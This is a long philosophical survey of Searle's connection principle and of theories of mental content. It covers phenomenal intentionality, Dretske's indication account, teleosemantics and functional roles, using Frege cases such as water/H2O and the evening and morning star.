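Kriegel suggests that "could" in the conclusion should mean "could, given the actual laws of psychology". If it meant only that there is no contradiction, almost anything could be conscious, since there may be no contradiction in the idea of a conscious amoeba. A repressed hatred could be conscious in Kriegel's sense, because repression only blocks it from becoming conscious.

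The conclusion conflicts with a good deal of cognitive science. Many linguists hold that children learn to speak by unconsciously applying grammatical rules that they could never become aware of. According to Searle, a child's mind contains no such rules, and a mechanism in the brain simply produces a regular pattern of speech that is useful to the child. He compares this change of view to evolutionary biology's replacement of explanations that treated nature as if it had a mind.

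### The premise about unconscious states

Kriegel considers the fourth line, that unconscious states don't have their aspects intrinsically, the most contentious part of the argument. Searle supports it with his remarks about neurons and with a thought experiment about zombies, imaginary creatures that behave like people but have no experiences.

Suppose engineers build a zombie that seeks water and program it to say that it wants water but doesn't want H2O. Searle argues that there is still no fact about whether it seeks the substance as water or as H2O, because other interpretations of its words would fit everything it says and does equally well. He takes this from Quine, who argued that behaviour leaves the meanings of words indeterminate. If there is no fact about the aspects under which the zombie represents things, then there are no such aspects, and its states aren't about anything.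 People do sometimes mean one thing and not another, so Searle concludes that consciousness must make the difference.

But a bare description of people's behaviour or neurons leaves out other things too. Kriegel points out that neurons have relations to things outside the head. They carry information about these things and may have the function of doing so. We can't find out what a coin is worth by examining its metal, because its value depends on how people use it. Perhaps an aspect similarly depends on relations that a description of the neurons leaves out.

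Searle can reply that these relations don't distinguish representing something as water from representing it as H2O, since whatever carries information about water seems to carry the same information about H2O. This is a serious difficulty for indication accounts, but the reply makes his premise depend on their failure. If indication or functional role can make the distinction, unconscious states can have aspects that don't depend on consciousness.

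Kriegel also presents Searle with a dilemma. Searle never explains how a *conscious* thought gets its aspect. If it does so through some subtle natural relation between the thinker's brain and water, then an unconscious state could presumably have the same relation to water, and the fourth line is false. The alternative is that a conscious thought gets its aspect in some non-natural way, which most philosophers of mind don't want to accept. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, make the complaint more rudely. In their view, Searle's argument is that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness that could be responsible for aspects, and he doesn't explain why it isn't the relative humidity instead.

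The joke is a little unfair. People know from having conscious thoughts that those thoughts have aspects, and they have no such knowledge about humidity. We can also know that something is true before we can explain it. But knowing that conscious thoughts have aspects doesn't establish that they have them *because* they are conscious.

Robert Van Gulick suspects that Searle's notion of an aspect already contains the conclusion. Searle says that an aspect must matter from the thinker's own point of view, and it may sound as if only a conscious being can have a point of view. The puzzle about Nadia doesn't presuppose so much, and the argument was supposed to settle whether a theory can solve that puzzle without appealing to consciousness.

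### What we can describe and what exists

Searle sometimes says that no neural description fully captures an aspect, and at other times that there are no aspects at the level of neurons. Prata, in *O problema da forma aspectual na concepção de Searle sobre o inconsciente*, objects that these claims are very different, since the first concerns what we can describe or infer and the second what exists. A glass can contain water even though a list of the positions of all its H2O molecules doesn't contain the word "water", and we need some chemistry to infer from the list that the water is there.

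Searle says his point isn't about what we can know. Yet he later accepted that if a man doesn't know that water is H2O, his brain is in one state when he wants water and in another when he wants H2O. He also told two of his critics, David Rosenthal and Max Velmans, that the structure of neurons encodes aspects. Prata thinks this concession ruins Searle's argument. He cites David Armstrong's remark that an unconscious belief must contain details that correspond to those of the conscious belief it can produce, since otherwise its power to produce that belief would be magic.

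The concession may be less damaging than Prata thinks. Searle can say that a sleeping brain contains differences that *would* produce different aspects, without containing the aspects themselves. Similarly, two records on a shelf have different grooves that would produce different songs, even while no music is playing.

The comparison works less well for unconscious states that are causing behavior. In Searle's example, a hypnotist tells a man to crawl on the floor after he wakes up. The man does so, and explains that he may have lost his watch there. Searle agrees that the man's unconscious intention to obey is the real cause of his crawling. Prata gives a more ordinary case, in which someone walks to the kitchen for a glass of water while thinking about something else. If these states cause actions because of how they represent things, their aspects seem to influence behavior even while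 the states are unconscious.

Suppose the hypnotist tells Nadia to close the curtains whenever the evening star appears. She closes them at dusk, complaining of a draught, but leaves them open when the morning star rises. A natural explanation is that she has an unconscious intention that presents Venus as the evening star and not as the morning star. Searle would say that a brain state made her close the curtains and could also have caused a conscious intention to do so. Prata replies that if the conscious intention never occurs, its aspect can't explain what she did.

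Kriegel describes a different way to keep aspects tied to consciousness, which is to deny that unconscious states have them. When a fish detects a whale and flees, its brain state carries information about the whale, and this explains the flight. But there needn't be any fact about whether the state represents the whale or only the attached parts that make it up, since the fish would behave the same way in either case. On this view, unconscious human states also carry information without having aspects, and can still explain behaviour.

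This reply has some force even in Nadia's case, because dusk and dawn are different conditions and a brain state could carry information about one and not the other. The reply is harder to accept for an unconscious belief that whales are mammals. If the belief has no aspect, then it isn't about whales as opposed to attached whale parts, although it seems to become so when she thinks about it. Kriegel doesn't decide between this view and Searle's. He notes that this view ties aspects to consciousness even more tightly than Searle's does, since a state must be conscious, and not just able to become conscious, to have an aspect.

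### Which states could become conscious

Searle considers people who have exactly the brain state that normally goes with wanting water, and who look for water, but who can never become aware of wanting it. They seem to have an unconscious desire that couldn't become conscious. He answers that their brain state is still of a kind that causes conscious desires, and that something must be blocking it from causing one. He compares them to people with blindsight, who respond to objects they say they can't see.

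If a state can satisfy the principle even when it is permanently blocked from consciousness, it is unclear which states the principle excludes. Fodor and Lepore argue that no one has found a version that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. They imagine a pill that makes people aware of everything their minds do when they use language. Nothing in linguistics rules out such a pill, so linguists can agree that the rules of grammar could become conscious in this sense. Linguists also have conscious thoughts about those rules, so they could accept a principle that required only some conscious thought with the same content. The principle conflicts with their work only if it says that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious.

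Fodor and Lepore doubt that every unconscious state could become conscious, because becoming conscious may change what a state does so much that it is no longer the same state. On one model of memory, each word you know has a stored representation with a level of activation between 0 and 1. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, its activation is too low for you to be aware of the word but high enough to affect your guesses, which tend to have the right first letter and number of syllables. Once the activation passes a threshold, the representation has quite different effects, so perhaps no single state could be on both sides of the threshold.

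They admit that this is a technical objection, and Searle can probably avoid it. His argument requires an unconscious belief to be able to cause a conscious thought with the right aspect, but not to become that thought. But he would then have to say which causes count, because cells that respond to salt in the blood help to make people consciously thirsty, and presumably these cells don't want water.

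### Phenomenal intentionality

Other philosophers have developed the connection between content and consciousness into a general theory of phenomenal intentionality, which is content that a state has because of what it is like to be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives the example of seeing a red cube. According to the theory, anyone who has that experience thereby represents a red cube, and no further connection to cubes is needed.

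The phenomenal intentionality theory has three versions. The weak version is that some states have phenomenal intentionality, and many philosophers who have no sympathy for Searle's views accept it. The moderate version, which is what people usually mean by the theory, adds that all other content depends at least partly on phenomenal intentionality. The strong version is that there is no other content.

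One argument for the theory is that experience seems sufficient for content, while other ingredients don't. We can easily wonder whether a state represents anything, even if it reliably occurs with red things or has a complicated role in a system. It is much harder to imagine someone having an experience of red in which nothing seems red to them. Critics can reply that what people find easy to imagine is a poor guide here, and that the same reasoning once made it hard to believe that heat was the motion of molecules.

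Accounts based on experience also explain error well. Charles Siewert argues that if it looks to you as if there is something X-shaped in front of you, you are right if there is and wrong if there isn't. No one has to interpret your experience first. It also doesn't matter how often such experiences are correct, so these accounts can allow for the possibility that nothing has the colours people see more easily than indication accounts can.

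In perception, it is fairly clear how experience could provide an aspect. In an example from Terence Horgan and John Tienson, a pen on a table looks red and looks to be at a certain place relative to the viewer. Similarly, Venus looks to Nadia like a bright point over the western hills at one time and over the eastern hills at another. But a glass of water looks the same to someone who thinks of it as water and to someone who thinks of it as H2O, so if experience separates these thoughts, it can't be visual experience of the glass.

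### Whether thinking has its own experience

Horgan, Tienson and many other defenders of the theory answer that thinking has a distinctive kind of experience, separate from seeing, hearing or feeling anything, which they call "cognitive phenomenology". One of their examples is the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can mean that it is boring to visit relatives or that relatives who visit are boring. The words sound the same in the reader's head either way, but Horgan and Tienson think readers will notice a difference in what it is like to understand them. Kriegel imagines two languages whose words look and sound exactly the same, but where a report about a distant war in one is a bedtime story in the other. A listener who knows the first language would surely have a different experience from one who knows the second.

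Critics reply that imagery and emotion explain such differences, since a war report brings up pictures and feelings that a bedtime story doesn't. Angela Mendelovici therefore suggests a case in which the imagery is the same. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million, and both look like circles. Suppose one person uses the word "megagon" correctly and another uses it by mistake for chiliagons. Each looks at the shape she has in mind and thinks "That's a megagon." They see roughly the same thing and say the same word to themselves, so any remaining difference in experience would have to belong to the thoughts. But someone who doubts that thinking has its own kind of experience can also doubt that any difference remains.

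Robert Wilson tried the experiment on himself. When he thought that George Bush was President, images from a televised speech came with the thought. After a short break, he thought it again and noticed nothing of the kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is compatible with the theory, since several different experiences could all give a thought the same content. But if the second thought really came with no relevant experience, it is hard to see what gave it any content.

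Water and H2O are a particularly hard test for these accounts. Inner speech can't be what distinguishes thinking about water from thinking about H2O, for a reason that Searle himself gives. A zombie's use of the words "water" and "H2O" doesn't determine what it means by them, and hearing the words in one's head doesn't seem to determine this either. Picturing a molecule doesn't help much, since someone could use the picture simply to represent the stuff in the glass. A defender of these accounts has to claim that *understanding* "water" and understanding "H2O" are different experiences.

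David Pitt argues that each thought has its own experiential character, which makes it the thought it is. He thinks this best explains why we usually know at once which thought we are thinking. A thirsty man, for example, doesn't have to infer from his behaviour that he is thinking about water and not about H2O. Joseph Levine suggests instead that we simply form a correct belief about what we are thinking, without inference or any special experience. Pitt replies that this works only if we also have the special experience.

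Some defenders of phenomenal intentionality think the experience of thinking is less rich than this. Brian Loar holds that much of a thought's content comes from its connections to other thoughts, in a network that eventually reaches perceptual experience. The man's two thoughts could then differ because only the thought about H2O leads to thoughts about hydrogen. This is more plausible than a separate experience for every concept, but it explains the difference by functional role. Experience only connects the network as a whole to something.

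### Beliefs that no one is thinking about

Most of a person's beliefs are not conscious at any given moment, and there is nothing it is like to have them. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality explain these unconscious beliefs in three main ways.

Some philosophers, including Searle, say that unconscious beliefs derive their content from conscious thoughts. Christopher Peacocke raises a difficulty for this view with the case of a man who sincerely denies that he is sexist, and whose conscious thoughts about women are all fair-minded, but who consistently treats women worse than men. We would naturally say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs, but the conscious thoughts he is disposed to have contradict them.

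In later work, Kriegel instead holds that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would attribute to it. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows every relevant fact about the world, including facts about experience. Such an interpreter would notice how the man behaves and could attribute sexist beliefs to him. The content still depends on consciousness, but now on the conscious thoughts of the possible interpreter.

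Galen Strawson, Mendelovici and Pitt deny that beliefs have any content while no one is thinking about them. On their view, a sleeping person is only disposed to have thoughts with content. This is closer to Searle's view than it may seem, because both sides agree about the dispositions and disagree about whether to call them contentful. But it has a strange consequence for Frege cases, since Nadia would have conflicting beliefs about Venus only while she was consciously thinking about it.

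Finally, some unconscious states might involve experiences that the person is unaware of. Pitt and David Bourget suggest this for some processes that cognitive science describes, though apparently no one has proposed it for ordinary standing beliefs. These processes could then have aspects of their own. But this suggestion loses much of the appeal of starting from experience, because people's awareness of their conscious thoughts was the reason for thinking that experience provides aspects.

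### Georgalis on the subject of a thought

Georgalis (2022), in *A Neo-Searlean Theory of Intentionality*, agrees that intentionality requires consciousness but thinks it is a mistake to ask "what it is like" to have a belief. The question has a reasonably definite answer for sensory experiences such as pain, but Georgalis objects that philosophers never specify the phenomenal properties that are supposed to distinguish one belief from another.

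Georgalis starts from the difference between what someone is actually thinking and the sentence they use to express it. A novice and a physicist can both say "Up quarks have color." In ordinary practice we can attribute the same thought to both, but what the novice has in mind barely resembles what the physicist has in mind. Georgalis calls what a person is actually thinking on one occasion a "thought-token". The same sentence can express many different thought-tokens.

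Georgalis gives two answers to the question of what a thought is about. In an example he takes from Kripke, Al and Bob see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones. If asked whom they are thinking about, they will say "Jones" without hesitation, but an observer who knows the facts can correctly say that they are thinking about Smith. Georgalis uses "minimal content" for the subject of the thought as the thinker conceives it, and "objective content" for the subject that an informed observer would identify.

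He uses the distinction to explain why substitution fails in belief reports. In his terms, Nadia has two minimal contents and one objective content. Anyone who reports that she believes the morning star is a planet gets the objective content right but misdescribes how she conceives of it. To report what she herself is thinking, a speaker must use the name that fits her minimal content.

This describes the puzzle clearly and avoids the dispute over whether thinking has its own kind of experience, but its support for the link with consciousness is less clear. Georgalis doesn't say what sort of event a thought-token is, except that something in the brain prompts the person to speak and that the person isn't aware of this event. The account involves consciousness because people know, without inspecting or inferring anything, what they take themselves to be thinking about. A defender of functional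 roles could try to explain this knowledge as a reliable ability to answer the question, and Georgalis needs a reason to think that such an ability isn't enough.

### Systems without experience

If the connection principle is true, a system with no experiences and no capacity for them doesn't represent anything under an aspect. It might carry information about water, and its states might have the same functional roles as a thirsty person's, but there would be no fact about whether it was seeking water or H2O. By the second line of Searle's argument, it would then have no genuine beliefs or desires. Nothing it said or did could show otherwise, because Searle holds that behaviour never settles which aspect a state has.

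The weak version of phenomenal intentionality says that only some content comes from experience, so a system without experience might have content of another kind. If an ideal interpreter can give content to unconscious states, it seems the interpreter could also give content to the states of a system that is never conscious. Colin McGinn, who is sympathetic to the idea that all content originally belongs to conscious states, suggests that talk of content in machines is metaphorical, a useful instrument, or dependent on the content of conscious states. A machine's states might then have aspects roughly as printed words do.

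These conditionals leave open which systems lack experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experience could turn out to consist in functional roles or in the kind of relations that indication accounts describe. In that case, any system with the right roles or relations would have experiences, and the connection principle wouldn't rule out its having aspects.

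## Whether indication can separate properties that always occur together

Searle's thirsty man wants water and doesn't want H2O, but any state of his that reliably occurs with water also reliably occurs with H2O. A short derivation makes this difficulty precise for indication accounts that use probabilities.

### Equal probabilities

Let F and G be two properties and *r* an inner state. Suppose that F and G coincide in every situation the theory counts, whether these are the actual occasions in a creature's life or all the occasions that the laws of nature allow. The situations with an F in them are then the very same situations as those with a G in them. So Pr(F) = Pr(G) and Pr(*r* and F) = Pr(*r* and G), and as long as Pr(F) isn't zero:

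> Pr(*r* | F) = Pr(*r* and F) / Pr(F) = Pr(*r* and G) / Pr(G) = Pr(*r* | G)

The same reasoning gives Pr(F | *r*) = Pr(G | *r*). A rule that assigns content using only these probabilities must therefore treat F and G alike. On Dretske's definition, for example, *r* carries the information that something is F exactly when *r* carries the information that the thing is G.

Roche and Sober hope that someone will find a better formula for the disjunction and distality problems. No formula could separate properties that always occur together, because the probabilities that go into it are the same for both. The thirsty man may still have two representations, but if they differ in what they present, something other than these probabilities must explain the difference.

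A defender of indication can respond by counting more situations, so that F and G no longer coincide, or by using something besides probabilities.

### What counterfactuals can do

Considering more situations works well for separating two properties that coincide by accident. Dretske holds that if all spheres merely happen to be plastic, a brain state can carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic, because the state depends on the shape and not the material.

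To put numbers on this, imagine a playroom that contains 30 plastic balls and 70 wooden blocks. A toddler has a brain state that occurs when she sees 27 of the balls and 7 of the blocks. In this room the balls are the only plastic things, so the probability of the state is 0.90 given a ball and 0.90 given something plastic. But there could have been wooden balls and plastic blocks, and if the state depends on shape, it would have responded to them as follows:

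| Toys | Number | Occasions when the state occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic balls | 30 | 27 |
| Wooden blocks | 70 | 7 |
| Wooden balls (merely possible) | 30 | 27 |
| Plastic blocks (merely possible) | 70 | 7 |

Over all 200 toys, the probability of the state is still 0.90 given a ball (54 out of 60), but only 0.34 given something plastic (34 out of 100). This fits the idea of indication, since Dretske always required a lawful connection.

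Indication can also separate two properties that a law of nature connects in only one direction. To show that a child has learned the concept of water, and not of things with oxygen in them, Dretske suggests testing her with rust and air, which contain oxygen but aren't water. If she has learned the concept of water, she won't apply it to them.

If the law runs in both directions, as it does for inertial and gravitational mass, no test can find one property without the other. Yet some instruments seem to respond to one mass and some to the other. A pan balance compares how strongly gravity pulls on two bodies. It doesn't work in orbit, so astronauts find their mass by riding a chair on a spring, which swings more slowly the harder they are to accelerate. Any lawful situation in which one of these masses is 70 kilograms is also one in which the other is, so the probabilities don't show which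 mass an instrument responds to. One could ask what each instrument would do if the laws were different, but the answer depends on which of the actual laws one keeps.

It seems simpler to say that the balance tips *because* of gravity's pull. Indication already includes this causal relation, so its defenders can appeal to causes within their own theory, though they must give up on deriving content from probabilities alone.

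Necessarily coextensive properties are even harder to separate. No triangle could be equilateral without being equiangular, so considering further possible situations doesn't help. Asking what would happen if a triangle were equilateral but not equiangular doesn't help either, because on the standard view, any counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is trivially true. It would be true both that the state would occur and that it wouldn't.

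### Dretske's orders of intentionality

Dretske knew that belief is more fine-grained than information. He grades states by how strongly two properties can be connected while a state's content includes only one of them. A state has the first order of intentionality if it can have the content that something is F without the content that it is G, even though all Fs happen to be G. It has the second order if this is possible even when a law of nature makes all Fs G, and the third if it is possible even when the connection is necessary.

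Simple instruments have first-order intentionality. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Dretske's Compass* explains how Dretske used a compass to argue that even such a device has a kind of intentionality of its own. A compass indicates where north is, but even if all polar bears live in the north, it doesn't indicate where they are, because the needle wouldn't follow them if they moved. Information alone provides only this first order of intentionality, while beliefs have the third.

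Dretske tries to solve this problem by looking at how a system codes the information it receives. Someone who glances round a crowded room may see all 28 people in it without believing that there are 28. The visual experience contains that information along with information about everyone's clothes and positions, much as a photograph would. Dretske calls this analog coding. A belief is digital because it picks out one piece of information and leaves out the rest, as the statement "There are 28 people here" does.

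This process helps with some necessary connections. A concept's content is the most specific information it carries in digital form, so a person can believe that a figure is square without thereby believing that it is a rectangle.

The method fails when each property necessitates the other. "Equilateral triangle" is no more specific than "equiangular triangle", and "water" is no more specific than "H2O". Each piece of information contains the other, so discarding one means discarding both. Coding can therefore produce a belief with the third order of intentionality only when one property is broader than the other.

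In *Minds, Materialism and Mental Representation*, Hegarty argues that Dretske can separate coextensive properties only by appealing to what the thinker already believes. Light from a red tulip carries information about its colour, shape and size, but a belief may be about the colour alone. If background beliefs select the colour, the theory uses beliefs to explain the content of beliefs. Hegarty thinks that without background beliefs the content is indeterminate.

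The tulip isn't the best example, since plenty of red things aren't shaped like tulips, and a child can learn to respond to the colour across different shapes. The objection is stronger with a fuel gauge, an example Hegarty takes from Peter Godfrey-Smith. A needle in the red indicates that the tank is empty of fuel, but also that it is full of air. In ordinary conditions these always go together. Background beliefs could decide between them only if the thinker could already distinguish an empty tank from one full of air, and the theory was supposed to explain that ability.

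### Symbols with parts

Fodor has a different answer for water and H2O. The concept H2O is complex and includes the concept of hydrogen. Nobody can think of something as H2O without being able to think about hydrogen, but a person can think about water without knowing any chemistry.

The two ways of thinking about a triangle fit this answer well. The concept of an equilateral triangle includes the concept of a side, and the concept of an equiangular triangle includes the concept of an angle. Sides and angles don't always occur together, since the open blades of a pair of scissors make an angle without being sides of a closed figure. Indication could therefore give the concepts of side and angle different contents. The two triangle concepts would then differ in their parts, even though they apply to exactly the same triangles.

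This is probably the best reply for concepts that people define or build out of others. But it relies on more than indication, because having the concepts of sides, equality and triangles isn't enough to think that a triangle has equal sides. Something must join the concepts in the right way, and the natural explanation is that the system processes them together as one structured symbol.

The answer also does not explain the difference between two simple concepts. For someone who learned "woodchuck" from one neighbour and "whistle-pig" from another, neither concept has any relevant parts. In the case of the thirsty man, the answer mainly explains what is special about thinking of something as H2O. It implies that his concept of water lacks a part about hydrogen, but not that the concept presents the liquid in any particular way.

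### What the frog's eye detects

Teleosemantics is supposed to determine what a frog represents when it snaps at a passing fly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor objects that natural selection can't do this. Suppose the small dark moving things in the ponds where frogs evolved were always flies. If snapping at flies helped frogs survive, snapping at small dark moving things helped them exactly as much, so the frog's selection history fits either description of its detector's function.

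Defenders of teleosemantics answer that biological explanations are about causes, and that two properties can coincide while only one of them is a cause. Another of Fodor's examples, in which a law of nature ensures that all and only creatures with hearts have kidneys, illustrates this answer. A parasite might find its hosts by their pulse. All its hosts would have kidneys, but its detector would have evolved because it responded to beating hearts, and kidneys would have played no part in how its ancestors found food. This reply separates properties that a law connects in both directions, and it uses only the "because" that is already part of indication.

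Asking which property of flies did causal work doesn't settle what the frog represents, because more than one did. Karen Neander points out that the frog's detector helped frogs by responding to small dark moving things, so that they could catch those things and be nourished by them. Being small, dark and moving explains why the detector responded to flies, and being nutritious explains why eating them nourished the frogs. Both explanations would hold even if the frogs' ancestors had also met many small dark moving things that weren't food.

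Neander and Ruth Millikan then choose different steps. For Neander, a visual state represents what the visual system evolved to respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrients, so its visual system can't have evolved to respond to them, and the state means something like "small, dark, moving thing". A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet therefore makes no visual mistake. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, may snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own legs, and this is a visual mistake.

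For Millikan, the state means "frog food", because the system that catches prey fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped. A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore wrong. This seems natural for a frog, but her approach has odder results in other cases. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which are drawn to red things and so climb a hill each morning. The climb keeps them away from predators called snorf. The kimu cannot recognise a snorf, yet on Millikan's theory their response to red seems to mean that there are fewer snorf in that direction. On Neander's theory, it means "red".

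Neander's reply stays within indication, since it depends on what causes the state. Millikan's depends on what the rest of the animal does with the state, which is a kind of functional role, though a historical one. Both replies can distinguish being food from being small, dark and moving, but those properties don't always occur together, since a thrown pellet can be small, dark and moving without being food. Water and H2O always occur together, so if an animal's ancestors survived because they found water, they survived because they found H2O, and no step in the causal history involves only one of them.

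The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a general argument that coextensive properties are not a problem for teleosemantics. If two such properties have different causal powers, as having a heart and having kidneys do, then selection can distinguish them. If they have the same causal powers, then on a plausible view they are one property with two names, and a theory of what states represent has only one property to account for. Any remaining difference between the representations must lie in their vehicles or in the part they play in thinking. The argument seems right, but some other theory would have to explain the aspect under which the thirsty man wants his drink.

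A few philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and David Papineau, don't mind if there is no exact answer to what simple animals represent. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* likewise counts indeterminacy as a defect only if science and common sense support a single content. On these grounds, one may accept indeterminacy in the frog's case, but it is harder to accept for a man who knows he is thinking about water and has never heard of H2O.

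### Aspects as separate properties

Venus is a more promising case for indication than water, because its appearances don't coincide. In *Representation and aspectual shape*, Shani (2009) proposes that representing something under an aspect means representing it as having some of its properties and not others. Someone may believe that Émile Ajar won the Goncourt Prize without believing that Romain Gary did, although Ajar was Gary's pen name. On Shani's view, thinking of the man as Ajar involves a different selection of his properties than thinking of him as Gary.

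Similarly, Nadia could have one state that indicates a bright point in the west after sunset and another that indicates a bright point in the east before dawn. These conditions never hold at the same time where she lives, so their probabilities given each state are very different. Indication easily separates the two states and explains why one goes with the evening and the other with the morning.

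But it is no longer clear that either state represents Venus. If the first means only "there is a bright point in the west after sunset", Nadia makes no mistake when she sees Jupiter there and thinks "there's the evening star". Her thought was supposed to be about one particular planet, but this content would fit any bright planet in the right place.

Dretske's definition has one slot for an object and another for a property, so it gives a reasonable account of how one thing appears to Nadia in two ways, at least for what she sees in the evening and in the morning. We could say that her evening state carries the information about Venus, the object she is looking at, that it is bright in the west. Her morning state carries different information about the same object.

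It doesn't extend to what Nadia thinks at lunchtime. No light from Venus is guiding her then, and she may be thinking that the evening star is a planet, or that clouds will hide it tonight. If she thinks that clouds will hide it, she certainly isn't representing it as shining in the west. Its usual appearance somehow helps to determine *which* object she is thinking of, but isn't what she believes about that object. Indication doesn't explain how a property comes to do this. The obvious explanation is that she uses the appearance to recognise Venus and then stores what she learns under that heading, as in a mental file, which makes the aspect depend on a functional role.

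### The qua problem

A causal theory may not even be able to connect Nadia's evening state to the planet. If the state represents whatever normally produces that appearance, it could represent Venus, but it could also represent the sunlit half of Venus or the current stage in the planet's history, since these produce the appearance too. Papic examines this difficulty in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*. Kim Sterelny named it the "qua problem" in 1983 ("qua" is Latin for "as"). It arises for any theory on which people can name a thing simply by being in causal contact with it.

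Suppose someone looks at an animal and says "I'll call this a cat." She is in contact with a cat, but also with a mammal and an animal. The causal contact doesn't seem to determine whether "cat" is a word for cats or for mammals, or even whether it is a word for a kind or a name for that individual. Someone naming a baby is likewise in contact with the whole baby, with parts of him, and with him as he is at that moment.

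Some of these alternatives are easy to exclude. One can rule out "mammal" by checking whether she applies "cat" to dogs, just as Dretske tests the child with rust. But the presence of a whole cat and the presence of undetached cat parts making one up coincide in every possible situation, so the derivation applies to them in full.

Michael Devitt and Sterelny conclude that the person who introduces a name must have some description in mind, such as "this animal". Papic objects that such a description already has content, and a causal theory was supposed to explain how words and thoughts get their content. Descriptions can also be wrong. Saul Kripke argued that if cats turned out not to be animals, people would still have been talking about cats all along. Max Deutsch tries to avoid descriptions by counting only causes that are relevant to the act of naming, but Papic argues that causal facts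 still don't single out one referent.

The qua problem is less of a threat to explaining how Nadia's states *differ*, because if it is indeterminate whether her evening state is about Venus or a stage of Venus, it is equally indeterminate for her morning state. But the problem does mean that combining an appearance with a cause doesn't automatically yield a thought about a planet.

### Shani's charge

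Shani thinks all the standard theories, including causal, informational, teleosemantic and conceptual-role theories, share a mistaken assumption, which he calls "input extensionalism". According to this assumption, the senses can never tell apart things that occupy the same region of space and time, so perception can't register one property of an object rather than another that it has at the same time. If this is true, the differences between aspects must come from inside the mind, and Shani argues that this is impossible.

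His argument starts by supposing that people are born with the resources for finer distinctions than their senses can make. These resources may have evolved because finer distinctions helped our ancestors deal with their surroundings. Then something in those dealings must correspond to the distinctions, and a creature could in principle evolve a sense organ to detect it, contrary to the assumption. If the resources instead evolved for some unrelated reason, the distinctions have nothing to do with representing the world.

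The charge is too strong as a description of Dretske's theory, since information can separate being a ball from being plastic even when every ball in the room is plastic. The evolutionary argument also has a gap. It can be useful to think of a triangle both by its sides and by its angles, because some problems are easier to solve one way and some the other. But this benefit comes from what a thinker can do with the two representations, and it doesn't follow that some sense organ could find a triangle with one property and not the other.

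Shani recommends replacing the standard theories with an account that starts from action. The psychologist James Gibson held that animals perceive "affordances", the possibilities for action that things offer them. A lizard sees a crevice as somewhere to hide. The surface of a pond can support an insect but not a person, and a small stool can seat a child but not an adult. Animals find these possibilities by moving about and noticing what stays constant as their view changes. For example, a plate projects an ellipse onto the eye from most angles, but certain proportions stay the same and show that it is round. Shani sees a full theory of representation based on action in Mark Bickhard's "interactivism", which holds that a creature represents its surroundings by having internal indications of what it could do in them.

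Affordances make perception selective and fit many of the ways things matter to animals, but they are still properties and can coincide with other properties. Suppose that for a certain child, the things that offer a seat are exactly the rigid, flat surfaces at knee height. A state that reliably occurs with one property then reliably occurs with the other, so the derivation applies again. A good answer is that the child sees the stool as a seat because she is ready to sit on it, but readiness to act is part of a functional role, so this answer relies on the family of theories that indication was supposed to do without. The answer also doesn't help with the thirsty man, since the liquid offers him a drink whether he thinks of it as water or as H2O.

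### Hegarty's dilemma

An indication theorist might accept these limits and say that indication provides only a coarse sort of content, which thermostats and compasses have as well as people. Hegarty (2021), in *A Dilemma for Naturalistic Theories of Intentionality*, argues that this response leads to a dilemma about Brentano's Thesis. Many philosophers accept this thesis, which says that a state is mental if and only if it represents something and doesn't borrow its content from elsewhere, as maps and sentences do. But critics have found that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's imply that saliva represents food and that the internal clocks of plants are representations too. If Brentano's Thesis is true, these would be mental states, and Hegarty thinks that accepting so wide a category amounts to giving up the ordinary idea of a mind. If the thesis is false, then explaining representation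 doesn't yet explain what makes a state mental.

Hegarty's dilemma is about which things have content at all, not about coextensive properties. But sufficiently fine-grained content looks like a natural way out of it, because a thermostat can't represent warmth under one description and not another. Dretske's third order of intentionality would then distinguish minds from instruments. But indication alone doesn't reach that order, at least when neither property can occur without the other.

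Hegarty also considers adding a condition on how a system uses its states. William Ramsey proposes that an inner state is a representation only if the system uses it as a stand-in for something. In his example, a car with no driver has a rudder that follows a groove shaped like the track and turns the wheels accordingly. Alex Morgan replies that plants do something similar, because their internal clocks let them turn their leaves overnight towards the coming sunrise. So this condition may still be too easy to satisfy. It also doesn't guarantee definite content, since the same groove would steer the car equally well round any track of the same shape.

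## Whether a difference in functional role is a difference in how an object is presented

An indication-based account can't distinguish the concept of water from the concept of H2O, because no situation contains one without the other. A functional-role account may do better, since a thirsty man can use the two concepts differently even though both apply to the same liquid. But using them differently may not be enough to make them present the liquid in two ways. Nadia's two symbols for Venus are a simpler test case.

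### Nadia before and after the discovery

The table lists some of what EVENING STAR and MORNING STAR do in Nadia's thinking, first while she believes they stand for two objects, and then after an astronomer tells her there is only one.

| Situation | EVENING STAR, before | MORNING STAR, before | Both symbols, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees a bright point in the west after sunset | She thinks "There's the evening star" | No effect | She thinks "There's the evening star" and can add that it is the morning star |
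| Someone asks whether it is a planet | She says yes | She says no | She says yes |
| She reads that the evening star has no moons | She concludes that some planet has no moons | No effect | She concludes that the morning star has no moons either |
| She wants to photograph it | She faces west at dusk | She sets an alarm and faces east | She finds out when it is visible this month |

We can predict her behaviour from the two middle columns. If a friend offers to wake her at five to see a planet, and says that it is the morning star, she will stay in bed. If the friend invites her out at dusk to see the evening star, she will happily go. A description that mentions only Venus and the property of being a planet gives no reason to expect her to answer the two invitations differently.

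Roles also explain why the astronomer's news is informative. Suppose Nadia has five beliefs about the evening star and four about the morning star. Once she learns that they are the same object, she can combine any of the five with any of the four, which gives her 20 new pairs of premises. Hearing that the evening star is the evening star would give her none. One of the 20 pairs combines the belief that the object is a planet with the belief that it isn't, so she also has to give up one of those beliefs.

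In *Translation and Meaning*, W. V. Quine describes an explorer who learns to call a mountain "Everest" when he sees it from Tibet and "Gaurisanker" when he sees it from Nepal. The example treats them as one mountain, though they are really two. Quine measures the use of such a word by which stimulations would prompt a speaker to accept or reject it. By this measure, the explorer uses the two names differently until he finds out that they name the same peak, and uses them alike afterwards.

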